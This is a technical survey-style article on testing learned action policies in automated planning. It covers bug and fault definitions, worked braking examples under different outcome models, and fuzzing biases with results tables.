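# Testing Learned Action Policies in Planning: Finding Failures, Measuring Coverage and Establishing Guarantees

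## Learned policies and the planning models they are tested in

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions to reach a goal. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current state, the available actions and the goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from that state to the goal. A learned action policy is a trained model, often a neural network, that chooses actions without this search. It takes the current state and returns the next action or a probability for each action. The system carries out an action, gives the policy the new state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or something stops it.

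People train such policies mainly so that they can choose actions quickly. Training takes time, but the same training can serve every problem in a domain (a family of problems with the same types of object and action), as Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Action Schema Networks*. In a larger evaluation, *ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) included up to two hours of training in the network's total time, so conventional planners led on the small problems. Thengetwork then overtook them, in most domains because it solved very large problems that the planners could not finish in three hours. Conventional planning still made more sense when there were only a few small problems to solve.

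Newer policies perform comparably to planners under much tighter time limits. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) allowed one minute per problem on test sets from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Their best policy solved 59.7% of the problems on average, compared with 54.9% for the planner LAMA-first. The ranking varied by domain. In the Satellite domain, LAMA-first solved 85.6% and the policy solved 66.7%.

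Anyone can check a finished plan by applying its actions one at a time in the model and seeing whether they reach the goal. A policy comes with no comparable guarantee for the states it has yet to meet, and its own decisions determine which states those will be. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can build up over a long run, so a policy that looks sound at each step may still end in an accident.

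### States, actions and runs

In an example from Toyer and colleagues, a robot has to drive from the kitchen of a building to the office. A state gives a value to every variable in the model, here the robot's location. An action has a precondition, an effect and a cost, such as the minutes it takes. For driving from the kitchen to the hall, the precondition is that the robot is in the kitchen and a path joins the two, and the effect is that the robot is in the hall. An action is applicable in a state that satisfies its precondition.

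The goal specifies values for some variables and leaves the rest free. A run is the sequence of states and actions that results from following the policy from a start state. A failure condition describes states that the run must never enter, such as those where the robot is at the bottom of a stairwell. A policy can reach the goal but enter one of these states on the way, or it can avoid them all and never reach the goal.

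### Three planning settings

In classical planning, every action has exactly one outcome, so the robot always arrives where it drives. A policy that picks one action per state therefore has exactly one run from each start state, and the tester needs to execute that run only once. If the run returns to a state it has already visited, the policy will repeat the same loop forever.

In fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planning, an action can have several possible outcomes. The policy still observes the whole state, but the outcome is not known in advance, and the model gives no probabilities. *FONDANT* (2026), a paper on algorithms for this setting, defines an action as a precondition and a finite, non-empty set of alternative effects. The robot's drive action, for example, might either move it to its destination or leave it where it was.

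A policy that keeps driving is only guaranteed to get the robot to the office eventually under an assumption called fairness. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) defines fairness to mean that if a run applies an action in the same state infinitely often, each of the action's outcomes occurs infinitely often. Even under fairness, the model sets no limit on how long the robot takes.

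Avoiding a failure condition is a harsher test. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a truck that moves along a line, speeds up or slows down by one unit at a time, and must not drive past either end. Slowing down may fail. In a simplified version, the truck rolls one space per step and brakes with three free spaces ahead. It stops at once if the brakes work and rolls on by one space if they fail, so four failures in a row carry it off the end. That run is possible in the model, so braking does not make the truck safe, and extra free spaces would only raise the number of failures needed. A fairness assumption does not help either, because every failed attempt leaves the truck in a new state.

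A Markov decision process adds probabilities to the outcomes of actions. It consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Planning papers often use the stochastic shortest path problem, a version with costs and goal states instead of rewards. The best policy in this version reaches the goal with probability 1 at the lowest expected cost. Classical planning is the special case in which every action has one outcome with probability 1.

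In Toyer and colleagues' version of the robot problem, driving works 90% of the time. If the truck's brakes were equally reliable and each attempt were independent of the last, the chance of running off the end would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The truck is unsafe in the FOND model but perhaps good enough in the probabilistic one. The choice of model for testing therefore depends on how much risk matters, as well as on what is known about the brakes.

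Probabilistic outcomes also limit what a tester can learn from a single run. In Triangle Tireworld, a standard test domain, a vehicle crosses a triangular road network and has a 50% chance of a flat tyre on every move. All locations along the two outer sides have spare tyres, but many in the interior do not, so the most reliable policy takes the longest route. A policy that cuts through the middle will sometimes cross without trouble, and a tester who saw only that run would find nothing wrong with it.

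### The policies under test

Four kinds of policy recur in the research on testing. ASNets (action schema networks) copy the structure of the planning problem. Their layers alternate between one small module per action and one per proposition (a fact that is true or false), and links join each action to the propositions in its precondition and effects. Actions of the same type share weights, so the trained weights fit a problem of any size. Toyer and colleagues trained ASNets on a planner's solutions to delivery problems with one to five toll booths, and the networks then solved problems with up to fifty.

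Graph neural networks achieve a similar result in a different way. One common form represents the objects in a state as nodes and the relations between them as edges, and each layer updates a node's numbers using those of its neighbours. The network may estimate V(s), the cost of reaching the goal from state s. The policy then evaluates every successor state s′ and picks the action with the smallest sum of action cost and V(s′). Alternatively, the network may estimate Q(s, a), the cost of taking action a in s and then continuing optimally, which requires evaluating only the current state. In Müller and colleagues' measurements, policies that used V took on average 4 to 18 times as long as those that used Q.

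In their first attempts at the faster type, the networks predicted the cost of the teacher planner's actions quite accurately but gave nearly the same value to the actions the teacher had not taken, so the policy often chose more or less at random. The error on the training data looked fine, and the problem appeared only when the policy had to act. Adding a penalty during training that pushed those other values up solved it.

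Q-learning trains a network by trial and error. It estimates the future reward for each action in each state and corrects the estimate from experience. Jain and colleagues trained small networks this way for their safety tests. A common reward scheme rewards reaching the goal and penalizes entering an unsafe state. The policy learns to trade one off against the other, so it can achieve a good average reward and still occasionally enter an unsafe state.

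A policy can also be a tree ensemble instead of a neural network. Each decision tree compares features of the state with a series of thresholds (for example, whether the speed is below 3) and outputs a number. Each action has its own set of trees, and the policy picks the action whose trees have the highest total output. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained such ensembles in 2024 to imitate neural policies. The ensembles were similar in quality to the neural policies on their benchmarks, and formal proofs of safety were typically orders of magnitude faster.

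A policy's decisions depend on the rule for choosing an action as well as on the learned model. Some systems consider only applicable actions, while others take the highest-scoring action even if the state does not allow it. Systems also differ in whether they sample from the network's probabilities or always take the most probable action. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023), in *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, observed that sampling eventually gets a policy out of a loop. For their deterministic policies, they instead barred any state the run had already visited, as Müller and colleagues also did. Under that rule, the chosen action depends on the history of the run as well as the current state, so a test that starts the policy afresh in the middle of a run may produce a different decision. Testing should therefore cover the whole decision procedure as it will be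 used.

### What the tester can see and control

A declarative model gives the tester the most options. It specifies preconditions, effects and, where relevant, probabilities in a planning language, so a program can compute every possible successor of any state. The tester can search for a better course of action than the policy's, estimate how far a state is from failure, or attempt a formal proof. However, the complete state space is usually too large to build, as Jain and colleagues stress, and a result about the model applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

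With a resettable simulator, the tester sets a start configuration, lets the policy run and watches what happens. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. Its simplest task, a car that must rock its way out of a valley, has a start configuration of two numbers. Its driving simulator needs 66, covering the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. A simulator can also help the tester find out whether a task was solvable at all. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes a search that sends sequences of actions to the simulator and observes their effects, without access to the rules behind them. The simulator does not provide a list of all possible outcomes, so if an outcome is random, the tester can only draw samples and may never draw the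 one that matters.

With the narrowest form of access, the tester can only supply a state and see which action the policy chooses. This is enough to compare decisions in similar states, or to check a rule such as never driving forward when a wall is directly ahead. Because it does not show what happens after the action, testers often combine it with a simulator. The method in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), for example, treats the policy as a black box but observes its interaction with the environment.

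Access to the environment and access to the network's internals are separate requirements. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical method that needs a formal model of the environment but only the network's outputs, and another method that needs the network's weights but no model of the environment. The second method can prove properties of individual decisions, but without a model it cannot determine their consequences.

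### Solve rate and test coverage

Planning papers commonly report the share of benchmark problems that a policy solves, and call it "coverage". In software testing, the same word means how much of a program's possible behaviour the tests have exercised. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) uses the word in the second sense, and examines a method that favours tests likely to exercise the policy in new ways. Here, "solve rate" refers to the first sense and "test coverage" to the second.

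A policy can have a high solve rate even when its tests cover very few states. In classical planning, a run of 200 steps visits at most 201 states, so fifty such benchmark runs visit at most about 10,000. A problem with only thirty true-or-false variables can have more than a billion states. The visited states are also a biased sample, because the policy's own choices led to them. If each action has two possible outcomes, twenty steps allow over a million different runs from a single starting state.

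A policy that solves every benchmark problem can still fail from nearby states. In *Debugging a Policy* (2022), Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues trained ASNets for several classical domains and generated new test states by short random walks from the start states of problems the policies already solved. In the Scanalyzer domain, the policy had solved all 50 benchmark problems, but on average it failed to reach the goal from 4.0% of the generated states, all of which were solvable. When the walks favoured states from which the policy needed long runs, the figure rose to 28.5%. These hit rates depend on how the generator picks its states, so they are not the chance of failure in ordinary use.

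The policies for two other domains, Gripper and Spanner, also had perfect solve rates, but the same method found no state from which either policy missed a reachable goal. The solve rate therefore did not distinguish these policies from the Scanalyzer policy. Steinmetz and colleagues also found a lower-cost plan than the Gripper policy's for about 90% of the generated states, an inefficiency that the solve rate did not reveal.

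Finding such states is one part of a test campaign. Jain and colleagues' safety-testing pipeline goes on to check whether the policy could have avoided the failure and to locate the decision responsible, and Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, add the repair. A full campaign runs in this order:

1. Define what counts as a failure.
2. Generate test states and search for failing runs.
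3. Measure what the tests have covered.
4. Confirm that a better decision was available.
5. Estimate how often the policy will fail in use.
6. Prove the properties that are within reach of proof.
7. Locate the unsafe decisions, repair the policy and test it again.

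## Deciding what counts as a failure

The simplest rule for judging a test run is that it fails if it violates the testing objective, for example by entering a state that satisfies the failure condition. Earlier research on testing sequential decisions generally used only this rule. In that research, as Steinmetz and colleagues described it in 2022, testers controlled how the environment behaved and searched for a sequence of events that would lead the system into the failure condition.

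Some of the failures that this search finds would have happened under any policy. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of traffic that makes a crash unavoidable and a two-legged robot in a position from which it cannot regain its balance. Retraining the policy on such cases is wasted effort because there is no better decision to learn.

Steinmetz and colleagues therefore counted a state as a bug only if some other policy would do better from it. Research on classical planning still uses this definition. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) defines a bug as a state from which the policy's plan is worse than the best available one.

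### Comparing the policy with the best alternative

The definition needs two numbers. V^π(s) is the value of following the policy π from state s, according to the testing objective. V*(s) is the best value that any policy can achieve from s. The state s is a bug if

|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0.

The absolute value lets the same formula cover objectives where smaller numbers are better and those where larger ones are. Three objectives come up most often:

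- For cost, V^π(s) is the total cost of the policy's plan, or infinity if the policy never reaches the goal. If the plan costs 12 and the cheapest one costs 10, the gap is 2 and s is a bug. If no plan exists, every policy has infinite cost, none does better than another, and s is not a bug.
- For goal reaching, the value is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. A long detour makes no difference.
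- For safety, the value is 1 if the run avoids the failure condition and 0 if it does not. Earlier testing checked only whether V^π(s) = 0. A bug also requires V*(s) = 1, which means that the failure was avoidable.

When actions have several possible outcomes, a policy has many possible runs from the same state, and the tester has to decide how to combine them into one verdict. In FOND planning, Jain and colleagues judge a policy by its worst run, so it is safe in a state only if none of its possible runs from there enters the failure condition. A state is safe if at least one policy is safe in it. Schmalz and Jain compare this to a game in which the policy chooses the actions and an opponent chooses their outcomes. The opponent wins if it can force a failure, however long that takes.

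A state can be unsafe well before anything has gone wrong. For example, a car that is too close to a wall to stop is in an unsafe state before it hits the wall.

In probabilistic planning, Eniser and colleagues call a state s a bug if the policy's probability of failure from s is higher than the lowest that any policy can achieve. A policy that achieves this minimum may still fail often, but its failures are not bugs.

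None of these definitions provides a way to find V*(s). Finding it exactly means solving the planning problem, so in practice testers confirm bugs by looking for evidence that a better policy exists, without computing the best one.

### Bug states and wrong decisions

A bug is a state from which something goes wrong later, even if the policy's decision in that state is good. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. The state in which it accelerates is a bug, but so is the state 27 steps earlier in which it turned a corner, because a different policy could have turned the same corner and then slowed down. One wrong decision can therefore produce dozens of bug states, so the number of bug states may be much larger than the number of separate errors.

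Steinmetz and colleagues rejected a seemingly natural alternative, which is to look for states in which the chosen action belongs to no optimal policy. Their counterexample has two states, s₁ and s₂. In each, action a leads to the other state and action b leads to the goal. The testing objective is to reach the goal, regardless of cost.

Suppose the policy chooses a in both states. This choice is optimal in s₁, since a policy can go to s₂ and then take b, and the same reasoning applies in s₂. But the policy goes back and forth forever and never reaches the goal. Both states are bugs under the formula above, even though neither decision is wrong on its own. Checking whether each move keeps the goal reachable would not reveal the problem either, because the goal is always one action away.

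The example works only if the detour adds no cost. If every action costs 1, going straight to the goal from s₁ costs 1 and going through s₂ costs at least 2, so action a is no longer optimal.

A policy that cycles forever without entering the failure condition still meets a safety objective, even if it never reaches the goal. If every decision leads from a safe state only to other safe states, no failure can occur. Jain and colleagues could therefore define a fault as a single decision, a pair (s, π(s)) where s is safe but at least one possible outcome of π(s) is unsafe. Algorithms that locate faults search for the point at which a failing run leaves the safe states.

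Cascioli and colleagues proved that a safe policy has no faults, but that a policy with no faults is guaranteed to be safe only if every possible start state is safe. A run that starts in an unsafe state can fail without ever taking the step from a safe state to an unsafe one that defines a fault.

### A truck with perfect brakes

We can work out these definitions by hand on a small version of Jain and colleagues' truck. The state is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of free cells ahead of the truck and v is its speed. In each step, the truck accelerates by 1, holds its speed or brakes by 1, and then moves forward by its new speed. Passing the end of the line is a failure.

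If the brakes always work, a truck that brakes at every step moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0. Its stopping distance is v(v − 1)/2, and no policy can stop it in fewer cells. A state is therefore safe exactly when d is at least v(v − 1)/2. The minimum is 1 cell at speed 2, 3 cells at speed 3 and 6 cells at speed 4.

Take a truck at (6, 3), with six cells left and speed 3:

- If it accelerates, its speed becomes 4, it moves four cells, and it arrives at (2, 4). It now needs 6 cells to stop and has 2. The decision led from a safe state to an unsafe one, so it is a fault.
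- If it holds its speed, it arrives at (3, 3). It needs 3 cells and has exactly 3, so holding is not a fault.
- If it brakes, it arrives at (4, 2), where it needs 1 cell and has 4.

A policy that always holds the truck's speed shows the difference between a bug and a fault. The truck goes from (6, 3) to (3, 3), then to (0, 3), and then off the end. Both (6, 3) and (3, 3) are bugs, since a better policy would have stopped the truck from either state. Only the decision at (3, 3) is a fault, because that is the last state from which the truck can stop.

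Failure is unavoidable from (2, 3) because the truck needs 3 cells and has 2, so the state is not a bug under any policy. However, the tester should find out how the truck got there. If a test generator placed it there, the policy is not at fault. If the policy held its speed at (5, 3), that decision is a fault, because the truck could still have avoided failure from that state. The tester should therefore not discard a whole run just because failure was unavoidable in its last few states.

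### The same truck with unreliable brakes

Now suppose each braking attempt fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and a failed attempt leaves the speed unchanged. Let F(d, v) be the probability that the truck runs off the end if it brakes at every step. A successful attempt takes the truck to speed v − 1 and moves it that many cells, while a failed one moves it v cells at the old speed. This gives

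F(d, v) = 0.9 × F(d − v + 1, v − 1) + 0.1 × F(d − v, v),

where F is 0 once the truck has stopped and 1 once it has passed the end. At speed 1, only an unbroken series of failed attempts causes a failure, so F(0, 1) = 0.1, F(1, 1) = 0.01 and F(3, 1) = 0.0001. The other values follow from these:

- F(1, 2) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19
- F(2, 2) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109
- F(4, 2) = 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.109 = 0.01099
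- F(3, 3) = 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.271
- F(6, 3) = 0.9 × 0.01099 + 0.1 × 0.271 = 0.036991

The factor is 1 when a failed attempt leaves the truck past the end, or too close to it to stop even if the brakes worked.

A truck that brakes immediately from (6, 3) therefore fails in about 3.7% of runs. If it holds its speed once before braking, it starts braking at (3, 3) and fails in 27.1% of runs. If it accelerates, it reaches (2, 4) and fails in every run, because it then moves three cells even if braking succeeds.

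Braking at every step is the best policy here, because a slower truck with more room is never worse off. The lowest achievable failure probability at (6, 3) is therefore 3.7%. A policy that brakes immediately has no bug in this state, although about one run in 27 ends in failure. A policy that holds once before braking was safe with perfect brakes, but here it has a bug, with a gap of 23.4 percentage points.

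One failing run is therefore weak evidence of a bug when outcomes are random. Eniser and colleagues also proposed a test that needs less computation. It fixes the simulator's random seed so that the environment behaves in one particular way. If the policy fails under that seed but another policy succeeds under it, they call the run a seed-bug.

A seed-bug can occur even when the policy made the better choice. Suppose one road has a 1% chance of a rockfall and another has a 30% chance. A policy that takes the first road has chosen better, but under a seed that blocks only that road, a policy that takes the second road succeeds, so the first policy's failure counts as a seed-bug. Eniser and colleagues acknowledged that a decision that causes a failure under one seed may be beneficial under others. In their three test games, most of the states with seed-bugs that their method found were also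 real bugs, and checking for seed-bugs was much faster than checking for real bugs. In a deterministic environment, the two definitions are equivalent.

### When the brakes may fail without limit

In the FOND version, no moving state is safe, because enough failed attempts in a row can carry the truck off the end. A stationary truck is safe because it can stay where it is, so the only faults are decisions to set off.

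Strangely, this means accelerating at (6, 3) is not a fault, and the state is not a bug even for a policy that drives straight off the end. The worst possible run fails under every policy, so the comparison shows no difference between accelerating and braking.

A tester who knows that the brakes fail at most once during a run can avoid this. In the worst case, the first attempt to brake from speed 3 fails and the truck moves 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops. It has exactly six cells at (6, 3), so braking at once is safe. Holding its speed for one step leaves only three of the six cells it may need, so holding is now a fault.

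| First decision at (6, 3), followed by braking | Brakes always work | Brakes fail at most once | Each attempt fails with probability 0.1 | Brakes may fail without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Fault | Fault | 100% of runs fail | Not a fault |
| Hold speed | Not a fault | Fault | 27.1% of runs fail | Not a fault |
| Brake | Not a fault | Not a fault | 3.7% of runs fail | Not a fault |

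The policy and the state are the same in every column, and only the assumption about the brakes changes. Whether something is a bug therefore depends on the planning setting as well as the policy, so a bug report should include the setting. A report of no faults under the last column's assumption would be true but almost useless. If the tester has no probabilities but knows that repeated failures are very unlikely, limiting the number of failures considered keeps the worst-case analysis informative.

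Cascioli and colleagues suggest another way to loosen the definition of a fault. The user sets an upper bound B on the probability of failure, and a fault is a decision after which the policy can no longer stay within that bound. If B were 5%, holding at (6, 3) would be a fault but braking would not. If B were 30%, neither would be a fault.

Even the best decision at (6, 3), braking at once, has a one in ten chance of leading to (3, 3), where the lowest achievable failure probability is 27.1%. If any outcome above the 5% bound made a decision a fault, braking would count as one. Averaging over the outcomes, as in the calculation of F(6, 3), avoids this problem. Cascioli and colleagues left fault analysis under such a bound to future work.

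### When to count every failure

Counting all failures is reasonable if the designers have made sure that every failure in the test setting is avoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues accept the older form of testing in that case, since comparing the policy with others would not change which failures count. Counting all failures may also be the only option when the tester has no practical way to search for a better policy. Mazouni and colleagues describe the usual fuzzing method as adding a test to the suite whenever the policy violates the testing objective. The failures found this way are candidates for bugs, since some may be unavoidable.

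People deciding whether to deploy a system also need the full count of failures, including those no policy could avoid. If a truck leaves the line in 3.7% of runs, its operator has a problem, even if the policy brakes as well as any policy could. The remedy is better brakes or a lower speed limit, but an operator who saw a report listing only bugs would have no reason to consider either.

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of failure by comparing the agent with a planner. If the planner can solve a task that the agent cannot, the method reports an agent error. If the planner finds no solution either, the method reports an environment error and flags that combination of task and environment as unsafe for deployment. In one domain, where an agent must cross a grid to a goal without stepping on lava,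 an average of 6,815 of the 10,000 generated tasks had no solution. An agent with an accurate model of the grid solved all the others.

The same experiment included an agent whose model left out the lava. It failed on about 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable tasks (67%), compared with 0% for the good agent. If failures on unsolvable tasks also counted, the defective agent would have failed on 90% of all tasks and the good one on 68%, which makes both look poor. The rates for solvable tasks show that one agent has a defect, but only the rates for all tasks show that most of these grids are unsuitable for any agent.

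A good test report gives the number of failures, how many were confirmed as avoidable, and how many the tester could not confirm either way. The last number matters because failing to find a better policy does not prove that none exists.

### Choosing the testing objective

Testing a policy against its training objective shows whether the training worked, but Steinmetz and colleagues point out that a different objective often makes more sense. A driving policy learns to balance travel time, comfort and safety, and nobody expects it to always find the fastest route. It must avoid crashes, though, so crash avoidance deserves its own test. Similarly, a tester can check whether a policy trained to minimize cost reaches the goal at all. If the test required a minimum-cost plan, it could report so many small detours as bugs that they would hide the states from which the policy never reaches the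 goal.

Training by trial and error gives another reason to separate avoiding failure from reaching the goal. Suppose a policy earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 100 for entering the failure condition. A policy that reaches the goal in 97% of runs and fails in 3% averages 94 points. Another policy never fails but gets stuck in 10% of runs and averages 90, so training favours the first. If the start state is safe, the safety test of Jain and colleagues reports a bug only in the first policy, because it considers the worst possible run and ignores whether the policy reaches the goal.

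For the same reason, safety should not be the only thing tested. A truck that never leaves its starting position passes a safety test in all four versions of the example. The tester can add a test of whether the policy reaches the goal, which a policy that does nothing will fail.

Whether every fault needs fixing depends on what the user wants. Cascioli and colleagues start with a user who wants the best safe policy, measured for instance by how often it reaches the goal. If a safe policy exists, any fault violates that user's requirement, regardless of what the policy gains from it. If none exists, reaching the goal may require some risk. For example, crossing a road carries a tiny chance of being hit by a meteorite, so a strict worst-case analysis would class stepping off the pavement as a fault.

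One of Cascioli and colleagues' own benchmarks has no safe policy. A truck delivers packages along an icy one-way road, and it can always slide past a package it was supposed to pick up. Every start state they evaluated can lead to a failed run, so the share of unsafe start states was 100% both before and after they repaired the policy. The share of sampled runs that reached the goal rose from 88.2% to 90.9%. The worst-case measure could not show any improvement in this domain, so the tester needed the goal-reaching rate to measure it. They still fixed the faults they found there, on the principle that a policy should be safe wherever safety is possible, even if some failures are unavoidable.

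## Generating test states in deterministic planning

In classical planning, a policy has only one run from each state, so a tester has to start it from different states to see different behavior. Choosing each variable's value at random would often give an impossible state, such as one where two blocks are each on top of the other. The random-walk fuzzer of Steinmetz and colleagues applies a sequence of actions from the problem's initial state, so every state it generates is reachable.

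### The random-walk fuzzer

The fuzzer keeps a pool of test states, which at first contains only the initial state. It repeats the following steps until the pool is full or time runs out:

1. Pick a state from the pool at random.
2. Pick a walk length at random, from 1 up to a maximum L.
3. Take that many steps. At each one, list the applicable actions, discard those that lead to a detected dead end, and apply one of the others.
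4. Add the state at the end of the walk to the pool, unless an optional novelty filter rejects it as too similar to what is already there.

A dead end is a state from which no plan reaches the goal, so it cannot be a bug. The fuzzer detects dead ends with hmax, which estimates the distance to the goal in a simplified problem where facts stay true once they become true. If the goal is unreachable in the simplified problem, it is also unreachable in the real one, but this check misses some dead ends.

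A walk can start from any state in the pool, so a state can be several walks away from the initial state. With L = 5, the average walk has three steps. If each walk adds one state, the 200th state is on average about six walks, or 18 steps, from the initial state, and closer if some steps undo earlier ones. The ASNets that Steinmetz and colleagues tested often needed hundreds of steps to finish a problem, so a pool like this mostly tests the policy near the initial state.

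### Weighting each step by the policy's run

In the simplest version, the walk picks each remaining action with equal probability. The alternative is to run the policy from each possible next state and make the states with higher-cost runs more likely. Steinmetz and colleagues used the length of the run as its cost. If the runs from three possible next states take 30, 15 and 5 steps, the walk moves to them with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A long run may mean that the policy is doing badly, or only that the goal is far away.

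If the policy fails from one of these states, the fuzzer immediately submits that state to the pool and gives it a weight of zero, so that the walk does not continue through a cluster of neighbouring failures. Besides steering towards long runs, the weighted fuzzer therefore keeps failures it finds along the way, whereas the uniform fuzzer keeps only the states where its walks end. The experiment did not separate the effects of these two advantages.

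In 2022, Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets in ten domains, using only problems that the policy solved from the initial state. They allowed pools of up to 200 states, walks of up to 5 steps and five hours of fuzzing. They looked for goal-reaching bugs, which are solvable states from which the policy missed the goal. In Blocksworld, where the policy rearranges stacks of blocks, weighting raised the share of pool states that were goal-reaching bugs from 8.5% to 64.4%. The share rose from 16.9% to 85.7% in Satellite, from 17.7% to 50.9% in Transport, from 21.0% to 44.5% in Storage and from 79.9% to 86.9% in VisitAll.

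Weighting helped least in domains with dead ends, where a fuzzer that looks for states on which the policy does badly also collects states that no policy can solve. The share barely changed in Floortile (4.1% to 4.6%) and fell in MatchingBlocksworld (5.9% to 1.1%). The Floortile pools had 186 states on average, and the policy reached the goal from only one or two of them. Almost all the others were dead ends that hmax had not detected. In Spanner, the policy failed from about 140 of 143 pool states on average, and all of these failures were unavoidable.

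The gains were generally smaller for plans that reached the goal but were suboptimal. Among the states the policy solved, the share with a confirmed lower-cost plan rose from 38.3% to 74.9% in Satellite but fell from 28.8% to 23.1% in VisitAll.

Weighting is also slow. Each decision by these ASNets took at least 0.2 seconds, so a 100-step run took at least 20 seconds. With ten possible next states at each step and three steps per walk, a single walk would take at least ten minutes, and five hours would allow at most 30 walks. In the four problems that Steinmetz and colleagues followed over time, the weighted fuzzer took longer than the uniform one to find its first bugs but tended to find more given enough time. They concluded that a meaningful result takes hours rather than seconds.

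### Loopiness, detours and surface

The cost of a run does not show whether the policy wasted any of it. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024), in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, proposed three weightings, or biases, that examine the shape of the run instead. Suppose the policy's run from s passes through the states s₀ = s, s₁, …, sₙ. Let c(sᵢ, sⱼ) be the cost of the part of the run from sᵢ to sⱼ, h(x, y) the estimated cost of the cheapest path from x to y, and h(x) the estimated cost of reaching the goal from x. Each bias takes the largest value over all pairs of states with i < j:

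Loopiness(s) = max [c(sᵢ, sⱼ) − h(sⱼ, sᵢ)]

Detour(s) = max [c(sᵢ, sⱼ) − h(sᵢ, sⱼ)]

Surface(s) = max [c(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (h(sᵢ) − h(sⱼ))]

Loopiness is high when the policy has travelled a long way but could get back at low cost, which suggests that the run is close to looping. In a domain without dead ends, looping is the only way a deterministic policy can fail to reach the goal. The detour bias compares part of the run with the lowest-cost path between the same two states. The surface bias measures progress towards the goal. On an optimal path, the distance to the goal falls at each step by exactly the cost of the action.

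For example, suppose a robot has to get from A to E, and each corridor costs 1. The policy drives A → B → C → D → E, although another corridor joins A directly to D. The run costs 4 and the best plan costs 2. With exact distances, the three biases are as follows:

- Loopiness: the run spends 3 getting from A to D, and the way back costs 1, so the value is 3 − 1 = 2.
- Detour: the run spends 3 getting from A to D, and the direct corridor costs 1, so the value is again 3 − 1 = 2.
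- Surface: the first move costs 1 but takes the robot from distance 2 to distance 3, so the value is 1 − (2 − 3) = 2.

No other pair of states gives a higher value. The three biases agree here because the robot can use every corridor in both directions. If the direct corridor is one-way, they no longer do:

| Direct corridor between A and D | Cost of the policy's run | Cost of the best plan | Loopiness | Detour | Surface |
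|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only from A to D | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only from D to A | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the policy's run is optimal, but its loopiness is still 2. A positive loopiness value is therefore only a hint that a run is suboptimal, even with exact distances.

The other two biases are much more informative with exact distances. Eisenhut and colleagues proved that if either bias is positive in a solvable state, the state is a bug. If the run reaches the goal, the surface value is exactly the difference between the cost of the policy's plan and the optimal cost.

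They also state that the detour value is positive for every bug whose run reaches the goal, but this can fail when there is more than one goal state. Suppose a robot only has to recharge, and one charger is one step away while another is three steps away in the opposite direction. Each step costs 1, and so does charging. A policy that drives straight to the farther charger has a total cost of 4, while the optimal cost is 2. The detour value is 0 because the policy took the shortest path to the goal state it reached. The surface value is 4 − 2 = 2 because it measures the distance to the nearest goal state.

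Calculating exact distances requires solving the planning problem optimally, which is usually too slow. Eisenhut and colleagues therefore used an estimate called hFF, the length or cost of a plan for the same kind of simplified problem that hmax uses. For example, a robot at A might have to fetch a parcel from B, two corridors away, and put it down at A. The best plan has six actions: two moves, a pick-up, two moves back and a put-down. In the simplified problem, the robot still counts as being at A after it has driven to B, so it doesn't need to drive back, and hFF is 4. All three biases then have a value of 2 for the six-action run, even though no policy could improve on it. Estimated distances can guide the fuzzer towards suspicious states, but a test oracle (a procedure that tries to prove that a better plan exists) still has to confirm each bug.

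Eisenhut and colleagues also limited how long the fuzzer runs the policy. It follows the policy for at most 50 steps from any possible next state, and for at most 200 steps in total at each step of the walk. If the first four states use 50 steps each, the fuzzer never considers the rest. Because of the 50-step limit, the policy-cost bias treats runs of 60 and 300 steps as equally bad when every action costs 1. They also changed the walk so that it always moves to a state from which the policy fails, if it has found one.

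### What the new biases found

The 2024 study tested ASNets in twelve domains and graph neural networks in six, again on problems that the policy solved from the initial state. Each fuzzer had an hour to generate a pool of up to 100 states, with walks of up to 5 steps, and the oracle then had two hours to check each pool.

The results are hit rates, the percentages of pool states confirmed as bugs, averaged over five runs. They count both missed goals and suboptimal plans. In Beluga, a domain about unloading aircraft parts and delivering them to a factory in the right order, the oracle confirmed 35.9% of the states from uniform walks and 51.8% of those from the detour bias. The table gives hit rates for nine of the eighteen combinations of policy and domain.

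| Policy and domain | Uniform | Policy cost | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASNets, Beluga | 35.9% | 41.7% | 51.8% | 44.4% | 41.1% |
| ASNets, Woodworking | 55.6% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 88.5% | 75.9% |
| ASNets, Storage | 47.6% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| ASNets, Blocks | 7.6% | 7.2% | 7.3% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| ASNets, Floortile | 11.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
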